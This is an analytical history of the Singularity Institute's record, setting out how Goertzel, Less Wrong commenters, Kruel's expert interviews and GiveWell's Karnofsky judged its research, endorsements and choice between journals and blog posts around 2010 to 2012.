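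Goertzel had a stake in the outcome, because the institute's argument implied that he should stop work on the project he had spent much of his career on. His own objections were also informal, and he gave no probabilities that a critic could test. But if his complaint that nobody had written the argument out was false, anyone could have disproved it by sending him the document.

The institute later conceded, in effect, much of this criticism. In the November 2011 discussion, Muehlhauser said that "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a new paper he had co-written, was the first work apart from Chalmers's to summarise many of the institute's key arguments with the clarity of mainstream academic writing. The paper came more than a year after Goertzel's post and eleven years after the institute was founded. The lack of an earlier one also helps explain why academics had not given a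 verdict, since an AI professor who wanted to evaluate the institute's case would have had to assemble it from blog posts, as Goertzel did.

Goertzel's appeal to other experts was weaker. The institute believed that projects like his would probably end the human race unless a theory of Friendly AI came first, a view he called the Scary Idea. He wrote that most of the knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with this view rejected it, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. Readers on Less Wrong asked for a reference for Bostrom, who had urged caution. It was unclear whether he shared the institute's view. Kurzweil was an adviser to the institute, so if Goertzel was right about him, at least one of its prominent supporters did not share its central belief.

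### The exchange of November 2011

When Muehlhauser took over as executive director, a Less Wrong user called quartz asked him how he would deal with the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Quartz said that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research, which would make it hard to recruit through professors, as it planned to, and was probably a sign that the research was not very good.

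Quartz supported this with Yudkowsky's remark at that year's Summit that most of what one needs to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, specialists in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work on the problem. They were not doing so, and quartz thought the institute's publications, including the paper on timeless decision theory, were mostly high-level arguments that fell short of the specialists' standards. This argument avoids the difficulty of judging expert opinion about the far future, because AI researchers are the right people to judge a theory of how AGI works even if they have no special insight into the end of the world.

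James Miller, an economist who taught game theory, defended the institute. Asked what research he had seen in enough detail to call high-quality, he replied that he was writing a book on the Singularity, had gone through most of Yudkowsky's writings and had an extremely high opinion of them. He also praised Shulman's paper on AI arms races and Shulman's paper with Bostrom on what human evolution implies about the difficulty of building AI. Miller was a working academic who had read the material, so it is not literally true that no academics took the institute's researchers seriously. As an economist, he was well qualified to judge the paper on arms races but much less qualified to judge work on AI.

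Shulman gave a longer list of supporters:

| Person | Position | What Shulman reported |
|---|---|---|
| David Chalmers | Philosopher | Considered the decision theory work a major advance, but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to bring it to academics |
| Steve Omohundro | Computer scientist | Had found the institute's work very helpful for his own research |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher at Oxford | Had found it very helpful for his own research |
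| Evan Williams | Professor of philosophy at Purdue | Named "Creating Friendly AI" as one of three inspirations for his dissertation, with books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls, and discussed it at greater length than either |
| Nick Beckstead | Doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers | Reported large benefits from discussions with the staff |

Shulman called these people a minority, though "not negligible". Williams's dissertation gave more space to a self-published document by a man without a high-school diploma than to *On Liberty*. Chalmers's opinion is the most valuable, since philosophers are trained to judge decision theory. However, quartz heard it second-hand, and Chalmers's frustration was also a criticism of the institute. Several of the others had close ties to the institute, and calling discussions helpful is weaker praise than calling the research good.

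Four of the five were philosophers, so the list does little to answer quartz's point about AI researchers. Shulman replied that only Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, a researcher named Marcello Herreshoff had done much of the technical work, and that Yudkowsky had been busy with his essays and his book and was reluctant to release anything that might help people build AGI. This may well be true, and it is an innocent explanation for the lack of recognition, since specialists had no finished technical work to admire. But it gives outsiders no reason to think the unreleased work was good.

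Dai then remarked that several years of writing for Less Wrong had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Shulman did not dispute this. He said that a growing number of talented people in mathematics and computer science were interested, some of them in doctoral programmes in AI, and that with enough money the institute could assemble a competent team. As signs of competence, he mentioned doctorates from the best computer science departments and exceptional results in mathematics competitions. For comparison, he noted that 21 past or future Nobel laureates had worked on the Manhattan Project. Shulman was therefore planning to use credentials to choose new researchers, while the institute's supporters were asking outsiders to look past its existing staff's lack of them.

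### A textbook and a series of interviews

The best-known sign of recognition from within AI came in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009), a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that universities around the world use. In discussing the risks of AI, Russell and Norvig summarised a chapter from *Global Catastrophic Risks* by Yudkowsky, who had no degree. They reported his view that designers should build friendliness in from the start while allowing for flaws in their own designs and for the fact that the machine will learn and change. The passage is short, in a book of more than a thousand pages, and it does not endorse his estimate of the danger or assess the institute's research. But it does show that two leading researchers had read him and thought students should know the idea.

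Kruel asked the experts himself. *Interview series on risks from AI*, an index of the results, lists 36 people who answered his questions. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* dates the project from 2011 to 2013. Most respondents worked on AI or computer science, but they also included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Kruel did not publish the number of people he had written to, so the response rate is unknown. He wrote to Minsky first and never received a reply. With the first group of interviews, Kruel also published anonymous messages from eleven experts who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published. One called speculation about AI "a waste of time", and another thought the idea of a provably friendly AI was meaningless.

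None of the questions was about the institute. Kruel asked when human-level AI might arrive, whether it could quickly make itself far more intelligent, and how likely it was to cause human extinction if nobody had proved it safe. The answers of the first seven people show how widely they differed:

| Respondent | Rapid self-improvement to far beyond human level | Human extinction from badly designed AI | Should people work out how to make AI friendly before building AGI? |
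|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | Under 1% | No more money needed than at present |
| Tim Finin | 1% within five years | 0.1% | No |
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero | No |
| Nils Nilsson | 90% within five years | 0.01% this century | Work should start now on a small scale, alongside AGI, and grow |
| David Plaisted | "A far out possibility" | Other disasters more likely | Yes, some kind of ethical system |
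| Peter Bentley | "It won't happen" | Extremely unlikely that AI would take over | No, intelligent machines would be friendly |
| Hector Levesque | "Good" | Low | It is always important to watch for risks |

Nobody in this group thought extinction likely, which supports Kruel's original suspicion that experts did not share the institute's alarm. But they did not dismiss all of the institute's case. Nilsson, a founder of the field, gave a higher probability of rapid self-improvement than Goertzel would have, but put the risk of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. One reader thought the two figures hard to reconcile. Nilsson measured intelligence by the share of human jobs that machines could do, so he may have imagined highly productive machines with no reason to take control.

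Nilsson also looked at the Less Wrong website and told Kruel that its goals were "extremely important", as Kruel reported in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. Nilsson was endorsing the website, though a commenter took this as a warm endorsement of the institute's project. His next remark, about how to get Fox News viewers to understand such blogs, suggests that he was thinking of rationality in general. Bentley found the discussion "a little silly" and told Kruel to worry about people's dependence on their gadgets instead.

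The interviews are imperfect evidence of academic opinion, partly because people who answer a stranger's email may be unusually interested in the subject or irritated by it. Paul Christiano, a commenter who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that the loaded wording of some questions could make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments. Steve Rayhawk, one of the institute's longer-term visiting researchers, suspected that some experts were unworried because they thought only of the machine-learning systems they built, which clearly could not redesign themselves. At Rayhawk's suggestion, Kruel began asking experts whether they knew the mathematical theory of ideal AI agents. Another reader warned that this could backfire because even open-minded machine-learning researchers regarded some of that theory as silly.

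Comments on Less Wrong also seem to have put off some of the people Kruel had written to. Under the second set of interviews, a reader quoted what appeared to be their reactions to the earlier discussion. One read, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another person was having second thoughts about letting Kruel post anything.

William Uther, a researcher interviewed in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, may have misjudged the institute because he did not know its work. He predicted that the problems with AI would be "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", meaning that machines would do harm by following badly chosen instructions too faithfully, not by turning against people. A commenter on the interviews agreed, and regretted that Uther seemed to think the institute had missed this point. Yudkowsky had given the same warning in his AGI-11 paper.

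## What did GiveWell conclude from the institute's record?

GiveWell decided not to recommend the institute to donors, and Holden Karnofsky, by then GiveWell's co-executive director, published the reasons in May 2012. He thought the institute's argument for its work was wrong and that its record gave donors no reason to believe its staff could do the work. He had begun asking about that record more than a year earlier. Like Kruel, he approached it as a layman and looked for experts who agreed with the institute, but he also asked what the staff had achieved, in any field, that outsiders could recognise as difficult.

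### The interview of February 2011

When Karnofsky interviewed the staff, he accepted more of their case than most critics did. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that building a Friendly one first would do enormous good. He felt intuitively that the institute's work would not help bring this about, but he gave this little weight because he knew little about AI. He looked instead at people who should know more about it than he did. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge them shared his doubts.

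He then said he saw few "impressive" achievements at the institute, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. He gave patents, publications and commercially viable inventions as examples of what it lacked. He said the publications it did have were in philosophy, and he doubted their relevance. Two of the three refereed chapters then in print were closer to cognitive science, but his doubt was reasonable because none of the three reported technical results in AI.

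Karnofsky thought that making AI safe required people with rare insight, ability and judgement, even if it did not strictly require patents or products. He thought such people should be able to turn those qualities into visible success somewhere, and that trying to do so would also make them answerable to something other than their own intuitions.

The staff first pointed to their supporters, above all Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and mentioned that Google had hired a friend of the community for its AGI team. They gave three replies about their achievements. They said they had often changed direction. For example, Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, might have become impressive, but he had decided that it solved the wrong problem. They were also wary of patents and products because any generally useful knowledge about building AGI might help someone build a dangerous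 AGI. Finally, they said they were already testing themselves by trying to publish in traditional academic journals.

Karnofsky understood the changes of direction but said that, as an outsider, he would wait for actual achievements, even if there were good reasons for their absence. The staff called this fair. He was less persuaded that developing products would be dangerous, and suggested that people with unique insights into AGI could develop something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it among themselves.

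Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that a donation was worthwhile even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by making a claim that is almost certainly false but would matter enormously if it were true. The institute's staff also rejected the argument. This made their record more important, because they had to show a reasonable chance of success and could not rely on the size of the danger alone.

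### Tallinn's answer

After the interview, Karnofsky planned to speak to Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days asking people around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. They talked by telephone on 10 May 2011. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any specific papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly.

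Tallinn did not name any. He said that he knew little about the institute's research and that its most important contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem. No other group had brought it to his attention before, and AI developers he had spoken to were not always aware of it. He said that Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on AGI and co-edited the AGI-11 proceedings, had told developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn considered tools clearly more valuable than awareness and wanted the institute to try to build them in future research. His examples included "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect.

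Thus, eleven years after the institute's founding, one of its biggest supporters valued it mainly for raising an alarm. That can be a good reason to donate, but it is not evidence that the staff could do the research.

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do such research yet and compared it to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what eventually happened. Tallinn answered that he put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He felt like someone with a terminal disease, for whom trying an uncertain cure is better than doing nothing.

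Tallinn used the same comparison to answer the demand for commercial products, arguing that nobody requires a cure for a fatal disease to have a profitable use elsewhere. That is a fair answer about products, but it does not settle the question of credentials, because a dying patient would still want to know whether the doctors were any good. When Karnofsky said that he was struggling for a way to evaluate the team, Tallinn drew on his experience as a programmer to vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problems that anyone must solve before building a safe AGI. An experienced programmer can judge how clever people are by talking to them, but Karnofsky was asking what the staff had accomplished, and Tallinn had already said that he knew little about that.

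### The assessment of May 2012

Over the following year Karnofsky read more, talked to more of the institute's supporters and sceptics, and became surer of his judgement. In 2011 he had treated his doubts as a layman's, but in 2012 he thought that they were highly relevant and that the institute had published no clear answer to them. He set them out at length for the readers of Less Wrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser commented on a draft, as did Kruel and Sinick, who had criticised the institute in 2010.

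Half of the essay was about the institute's argument. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that a supposedly Friendly AI would turn out disastrously, even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the theory behind it, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He also thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. He objected that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which he thought much safer than an agent with its own goals. Like Google Maps, such software works out and displays options without acting on them.

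The other half of Karnofsky's criticism concerned the institute's competence, which he judged by its record. He thought its written arguments were weak. He had read most of the Sequences and a very large share of its other public writing, so nobody could tell him, as Yudkowsky had told Kruel, that he had not read enough. He had found no clear response to any of his main objections. One of the institute's chief goals was to make people aware of the dangers of AI, so he took its failure to argue clearly as a sign of poor competence in general. Goertzel had made a similar complaint in 2010.

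Yudkowsky answered part of this in June 2012. He thought it unfair to treat the silence about tool AI as negligence, because John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other eminent researchers had not thought of it as the obvious solution either. He said AI researchers and futurists had each proposed their own obvious solution, and the institute could not have dealt with them all. This is a good defence of the omission, which Karnofsky had called one of the things that bothered him most, and it weakens his criticism on that point. It does not explain why the institute had not responded clearly to the other objections. Wei Dai had raised at least one of them, the risk of error in a proof of safety, on Less Wrong in 2011.

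Karnofsky also thought that the institute would have had more impressive endorsements if its claims were as important as it believed and it argued for them well. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute raised in the year before the 2011 interview, but Karnofsky knew of no public statement by either man agreeing with its specific views. Based on their talks at the Summit, he thought they disagreed with it, because Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and Kurzweil thought safety depended on openness and strong institutions. He suspected that they supported the institute because of the Summit or an interest in ambitious technology. He did not discuss Looks, whose remark, if Tallinn remembered it correctly, was much closer to the kind of endorsement he wanted, though Looks had praised Yudkowsky's warnings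 and said nothing about the institute's research.

Karnofsky also thought that the institute avoided outside tests. A charity can't judge its performance by sales as a business can, so it must create its own measure. The targets he saw in the institute's 2011 plan were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. The institute also had not publicly acknowledged that it had fallen short and explained what it would change.

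In comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, people who knew the institute from the inside gave examples that support Karnofsky's criticism. Muehlhauser wrote that when he became executive director and phoned the official advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Another participant, who had offered to help run the organisation, recalled that the visiting fellows' programme gave its members points for writing conference papers and for earning karma on Less Wrong, which reflects the approval of the site's other readers. Only the papers exposed the fellows to the opinion of people who did not already share the institute's outlook.

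The institute taught rationality, but Karnofsky thought that its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational without compelling evidence. Admirers had offered him the Sequences as proof. He enjoyed the essays and agreed with nearly all of them, but he compared them to sensible essays about basketball, which would not show that their author could play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. He thought that overconfidence was already doing harm, because the institute seemed to blame its failure to persuade people on their inferior reasoning instead of re-examining its own arguments. He also thought it made the institute too selective about whom it hired and whose criticism it took seriously. One participant in the 2010 discussions had noticed the same habit in the treatment of Kruel.

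Finally, Karnofsky thought the institute's activities did not match its goals. Its output of publications per person seemed low to him, which agrees with the tally of its refereed papers. Most of the staff's time seemed to go to Less Wrong posts, rationality training and similar work, and Yudkowsky was writing books for a general audience. If the institute believed that a more rational public would eventually give it more and better support, Karnofsky wrote, it had even more reason to test whether its own views came from superior rationality.

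Karnofsky also admired the staff's sincerity and their preference for being right over being polite, and he had a positive impression of the new leadership. But Muehlhauser had been in charge for only six months, and Karnofsky thought it reasonable to judge an organisation by its track record.

### Does a lack of achievements show a lack of ability?

Most of these points depend on one inference. The institute's mission required people with rare ability, such people can usually show it in achievements that others can judge, and the institute had few achievements of that kind. In 2011 Karnofsky concluded from this only that donors had no good reason to think the staff had rare ability. He did not make the stronger claim that they probably lacked it. In 2012 he still relied mainly on the weaker claim, although he now also saw "specific reasons to be pessimistic".

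An example with invented figures shows how the two conclusions differ. Suppose 5% of groups with such an ambition have the ability they need. Over ten years, an able group has a 70% chance of some success that outsiders would recognise, and any other group has a 10% chance. If a group has nothing to show after ten years, the probability that it is able falls from 5% to about 1.7%. Now suppose able groups spend the ten years on other things, so their chance of a recognisable success is only 15%. The same empty record then lowers the probability only to about 4.7%.

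The strong conclusion therefore depends on how hard the institute had tried to achieve things that outsiders could recognise, and its staff could reasonably say that for most of its history it had not tried hard. The weaker conclusion holds whether or not it had tried, because the probability starts low and nothing has raised it. Karnofsky explained that donors tend to start with too high an estimate because the organisations they have heard of are mostly successful, which leads them to overestimate how well a typical ambitious project turns out.

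The institute's three replies from 2011 vary in how well they answer this inference. The frequent changes of direction explain why Flare came to nothing, but the institute dropped Flare in 2003, about eight years before the interview. In between, Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, which many people read and admired, though a popular series of essays is little evidence of the ability to do AI research. A lack of outside tests might also have helped cause the changes, because a group without them may discover late that a project is going badly.

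The reply about danger was stronger than Karnofsky acknowledged. He had called translation a benign area, yet in 2017 researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, to improve machine translation. It is hard to predict which useful techniques will bring AGI closer. But the reply applies only to products and techniques. A journal article on decision theory, or a proof like de Blanc's about unbounded utility, would have shown ability without helping anyone build AGI. The institute had also helped fund OpenCog, so it had not always followed its own rule against bringing AGI closer.

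The institute accepted Karnofsky's principle when it pointed to its attempts to publish, since journal referees are outsiders who can reject its work. But this outside review had hardly begun, and at the end of 2011 the institute still had no journal article.

### What Muehlhauser conceded

After reading a draft of Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser wrote that he generally thought its complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute "in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favour. But one reader, in *How many people here agree with Holden?*, asked why the institute seemed so certain that it had presented valid reasoning badly, rather than presented invalid reasoning. Muehlhauser's response did assume that the institute was right on the points it had not yet answered,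 and outsiders could not check this until someone wrote out the answers.

In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what he had changed since September 2011. He admitted that the institute had produced very few peer-reviewed papers before then and said it was only now reaching a "basic" level of organisational function. Yudkowsky replied that these improvements could not have happened without more money than the institute used to have. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost almost nothing and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He blamed "a gap in general rationality" instead. He also said that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. He later raised his opinion of Yudkowsky's rationality, after a conversation made several apparent blunders look harder to foresee.

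Yudkowsky explained that he had meant something narrower. He had known that he could not run the organisation and had hoped that others would while he wrote the Sequences and worked on Friendly AI, but they had not succeeded either. He also argued that choosing good mathematical problems is a different skill from managing a nonprofit, and that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. He said that anyone his writings had not convinced that he could choose such problems should probably fund the Center for Applied Rationality instead.

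His distinction is sound, since many good mathematicians would run a charity badly, but one commenter argued that an institute that had neglected basic, well-understood management advice might also have neglected the basics of AI when it disagreed with mainstream researchers. Another doubted that the two failings were closely related. Poor management is weak evidence about mathematical ability, but it counts somewhat against a claim to superior rationality in general, which ought to include knowing when to look things up.

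### What he disputed

In his full reply in July 2012, Muehlhauser largely agreed with Karnofsky about endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get them. He thought the best evidence of recognition was Russell and Norvig's textbook, which discussed Friendly AI and the work of people associated with the institute but ignored the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics.

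He also agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could. He rejected commercial products as a test because they would distract the staff from their main work, and he pointed out that a group making forecasts 30 years ahead cannot quickly learn whether it is right. But he noted that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did similar work and had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. Outside recognition was therefore possible in this field, at least for researchers with university posts.

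He accepted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the leaders had often run the organisation irrationally. But he said Karnofsky was misusing the word, which in cognitive science means forming accurate beliefs and choosing well in light of one's goals. He thought rationality in this sense only weakly predicted worldly success. Karnofsky replied that he considered rationality a strong though imperfect predictor among people as privileged as the institute's staff and supporters. A commenter suggested that they might be talking about different abilities, because psychologists mostly test whether people avoid well-known biases and leave out the more practical errors that ruin projects.

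Muehlhauser defended the institute's use of its time by saying it had needed to build a movement first. He said a Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, and that finding suitable mathematicians required a large enough community. The staff had given a similar figure in 2011, so he was not inventing an excuse. His defense explains why the institute had no full research team, but not why it published so few papers. In 2011 the staff had told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for additional funding, and Muehlhauser himself had said that research papers cost less than some of the institute's past projects, such as funding Goertzel's AGI work.

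### The advice to donors

Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money. Those who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction could put it into a donor-advised fund, which holds money for charity until the donor chooses a recipient. He thought this would probably do more for the institute's mission than a donation would, because it would give the institute a reason to improve. Still, he thought there was a stronger case for giving the institute some money than for giving it as much as it then had. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply and said that better achievements or endorsements could change his mind. Muehlhauser nominated three replies totaling about 14,000 words.

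Neither man persuaded the other, partly because they were making different comparisons. Muehlhauser asked which organisation a donor worried about AI should support, and only the Oxford institute was working on the problem as directly as the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky compared the Singularity Institute with every charity that asks for money. He also thought that an organisation with a broad mission, such as reducing the risks of AI by whatever means work, needed a more impressive team than one with a narrow task, because outsiders have fewer specific results to check. Muehlhauser had cited the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's popular *Harry Potter* fan fiction as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were sufficient.

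Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors followed his advice. This was a good question, because money in a fund does no good until there is something better to spend it on. Yudkowsky's account of the institute's recovery also counts against Karnofsky's view that withholding money would improve it. Yudkowsky said the institute could afford to keep Muehlhauser on, before anyone knew he would become executive director, only because donors had kept giving while it was badly run. On the other hand, Muehlhauser had said that most of his reforms were cheap, and the institute had not made them in eleven years of receiving donations.

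## Could blog posts and private discussion replace journal papers?

Blog posts and private discussion could replace journals for working out ideas, and the institute did most of its thinking that way. They were a much poorer replacement for outside review, and they left people like Karnofsky with little evidence for judging the institute. People in the institute's circle had been arguing about this for a year before he published his assessment, and Muehlhauser took several positions. He recommended journals in March 2011 and gave reasons against them in April. In December, as executive director, he said the institute should mostly release blog posts and working papers. In June 2012 he defended papers against a Less Wrong post that called them a terrible forum for discussion.

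### Muehlhauser's reasons for and against

By March 2011 Muehlhauser had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic field that studies how to make machines behave morally. He thought that on the most important questions it had not caught up with where Yudkowsky was in about 2001, partly because the institute had never explained its ideas in the language and journals these academics used. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* he gave five reasons for doing so:

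- Donors would take the institute more seriously.
- It would look more credible in general.
- Its staff could answer common questions, such as why nobody should just program an AI to maximise human happiness, with a short, well-referenced article instead of dozens of linked blog posts.
- Able researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky might help solve the problem.
- Journals would bring criticism, some of it valid.

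He added the point about criticism only after a commenter said that it ought to be the main purpose of any publication.

After Muehlhauser joined the institute in April, he learned why the staff did not try harder to publish in journals, and he listed their reasons in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. Articles on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to get more attention than journal articles, which took a lot of time, money and expertise. The staff also thought that reviewers were biased, that journals disliked novelty, and that it was easier to influence established academics, as Shulman was doing, than to become established themselves. Muehlhauser gave each reason one sentence and declined to elaborate, so most of the argument took place in the comments.

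One commenter checked the claim about attention on Google Scholar and found that both of Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had more citations than his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. Citation counts miss most ordinary readers, but scholars were the people the institute was failing to reach. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably later appeared in journals, which makes them poor evidence that journals are unnecessary. A mathematician added that people in his field were somewhat more likely to look at a preprint if a major journal had accepted it.

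A commenter asked how much extra work a journal article took once someone had written up the ideas. Muehlhauser answered in December that writers spend most of their time on a paper after a journal accepts it, with dozens of hours of "tweaking". This is doubtful because referees usually ask for heavy revisions before acceptance, and Muehlhauser had said in March that he had never published in a philosophy journal.

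Spreading ideas through established academics took few resources, but it left little public record of the institute's contribution. When commenters objected that Shulman's collaborations were themselves mainstream publication, Muehlhauser replied that so far Shulman had usually appeared only in the acknowledgements. A donor judging the institute would have been unlikely to notice those mentions.

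The commenters also raised a benefit of refereeing that was on neither of his lists. One wrote that a good paper usually comes back from a journal with detailed criticisms and ends up much better. Reviewers also stop authors from making unreasonable claims, misdescribing other people's theories or citing only the literature that suits them. Specialists can spot these faults themselves, so the protection mainly helps readers from neighbouring fields. Nearly all of the institute's readers were in that group, because its subject lay between philosophy and computer science.

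### How "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" would have had to change

In his March post Muehlhauser had shown what a journal would demand by imagining that he and Yudkowsky were rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" for one in 2004. He stressed that Yudkowsky had not written it for a journal, so he was not criticising it for failing to be a journal article. Much of the work would have been translation:

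| Yudkowsky's word | What a philosopher would write |
|---|---|
| Volition | Informed desire, or what a person would want if fully informed |
| Spread | Uncertainty |
| Muddle | Inconsistency or incoherence |
| Extrapolate | Two separate ideas: finding the right means to an end, and changing the end itself |

The first three changes are mostly courtesies to the reader, but the word "extrapolate" hides a real problem. In Yudkowsky's example of the diamond in box B, the person wants the diamond throughout and picks box A only to get it. To find out what this person "really" wants, an AI has to correct one belief about the boxes, and anyone can check the correction by opening them.

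Yudkowsky also used the word for what people would want if they "had grown up farther together" and were more the people they wished to be. In this case, people's goals change. A person who now cares mostly about status might come to care about friendship. The result may depend on which experiences the person has, and in what order, and nobody can open a box to check the answer. A reader could therefore accept the diamond example and still doubt that an AI should act on the wishes of people who have changed in ways that nobody has yet been through. Because Yudkowsky used one word for both cases, the diamond example seemed to support the harder one.

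According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful and said he had left it out because the paper did not go into much detail about how to carry out the proposal. That is reasonable for a sketch, but readers also need the distinction to judge whether the proposal is a good one.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" contained no citations, although philosophers had long debated what people would want under ideal conditions. Muehlhauser pointed to David Sobel as the writer of one of the major papers in that debate. Sobel is known for arguing that nobody could be the fully informed judge that such theories require, because some experiences rule out others. For example, a person who has known every way of life can't also know how it feels to live in a closed religious community without having known any other. An AI that tried to work out what people would want "if we knew more"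 would face this difficulty.

The missing references wasted readers' time and made the theory harder to understand. One commenter searched for "idealised preference", the academic term Muehlhauser had supplied, and discovered that some of their own objections to Yudkowsky's theory were standard ones. Others had already stated these objections carefully and presumably replied to them, but a reader of Yudkowsky's paper had no way to find this out. Muehlhauser himself had tried to read the paper several times and had given up before he fully understood it. He did not know whether Yudkowsky had overcome the usual objections. He thought the theory was probably more open to them than its academic rivals because it was more ambitious, but that it might also be the only one that would make the future go well.

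Yudkowsky thought the institute could probably ignore anything written for other philosophers, since its real audience was the general public and competent AGI researchers. He had opened Sobel's paper looking for details he could use, but after a couple of pages decided not to read it unless somebody produced a "human-readable version". Muehlhauser replied that the researchers he had in mind read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, which publish papers in the academic style. He agreed that Sobel's prose was bad but cited Bostrom as a philosopher who writes clearly for journals, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

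Yudkowsky's complaint about Sobel's prose may have been fair, but the difficulty Sobel raised remains. A referee who knew the literature would probably have asked for an answer to it, which nobody on Less Wrong could insist on.

### The Polymath Project

When quartz asked about rigour in November 2011, Muehlhauser at first took the question to be about journals and answered it that way in a video released in December. He said the institute's lack of journal papers had been his own main worry about it until he learned the reasons. He argued that researchers have to publish in journals to get tenure, but that someone trying to solve a hard problem quickly has no reason to wait up to two years for a publisher. He read out a passage from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery* about a case in which a blog had worked better.

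In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, posted a hard problem on his blog and invited anyone to help solve it. For seven hours nobody commented. Then Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, suggested an easier variation. Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, commented fifteen minutes later, and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, followed three minutes after that. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, totalling more than 170,000 words. Gowers then announced that he was confident they had solved the problem, along with a harder one that included it.

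Muehlhauser said the institute had already done the same thing, though not quite as fast. Yudkowsky had posted open problems in decision theory, readers had proposed solutions and improved on them, and the work had continued at a workshop and on a mailing list.

The comparison is fair as an account of how people find ideas, and Dyer's part in the project supports the institute, since he made a suggestion alongside two Fields medallists without holding a research post. The comparison is much weaker as an argument against journals. Gowers and his collaborators used the blog in place of conversations at a blackboard to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is roughly that in noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, anyone who holds a fixed share of the squares must have a complete line. Mathematicians already knew that it was true, everyone in the discussion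 agreed on what would count as a proof, and several of them were among the best judges of proofs in the world. They still spent months tidying up the argument and sent it to referees before publishing it in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

Decision theory has no such agreed test. A participant can prove that following a certain rule wins the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and others can check the proof. But philosophers disagree about whether winning the million shows that the rule is rational, and a group that already agrees on the answer will not find objections to it by checking one another's mathematics.

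Some academics shared Muehlhauser's hope that discussion might replace papers. In his blog post *Waste papers*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson looked forward to permanent archives of exchanges like the emails co-authors send each other before writing a paper, in which one person says how to prove a claim, another asks about an awkward case, and the first responds. He thought the conclusions of such a discussion would be as reliable as a paper if the participants were serious researchers. The institute's critics were unsure whether its participants met that condition, and they could not settle the question by pointing to the discussion itself.

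### Perelman and Ramanujan

Commenters on Muehlhauser's April post had debated the same idea. One quoted a speaker at a sceptics' conference who had said, roughly, that unpublished work might be correct but is not science. Another replied with the example of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Perelman posted his proof on arXiv, a public preprint archive, and never submitted it to a journal, as the mathematician Khovanova (2013) also noted.

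A third commenter pointed out that versions of the proof had since appeared in a book from the American Mathematical Society and in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a million-dollar prize for the proof, required the solution to stand unchallenged in refereed form for some years before it would pay. Perelman put his preprints online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute offered him the prize in 2010. Other mathematicians wrote the published versions, after several teams had spent about three years working through his terse papers. Perelman skipped the referees, but experts checked his proof far more thoroughly than almost any journal article because he was an established mathematician who claimed to have solved one of the best-known problems in their subject.

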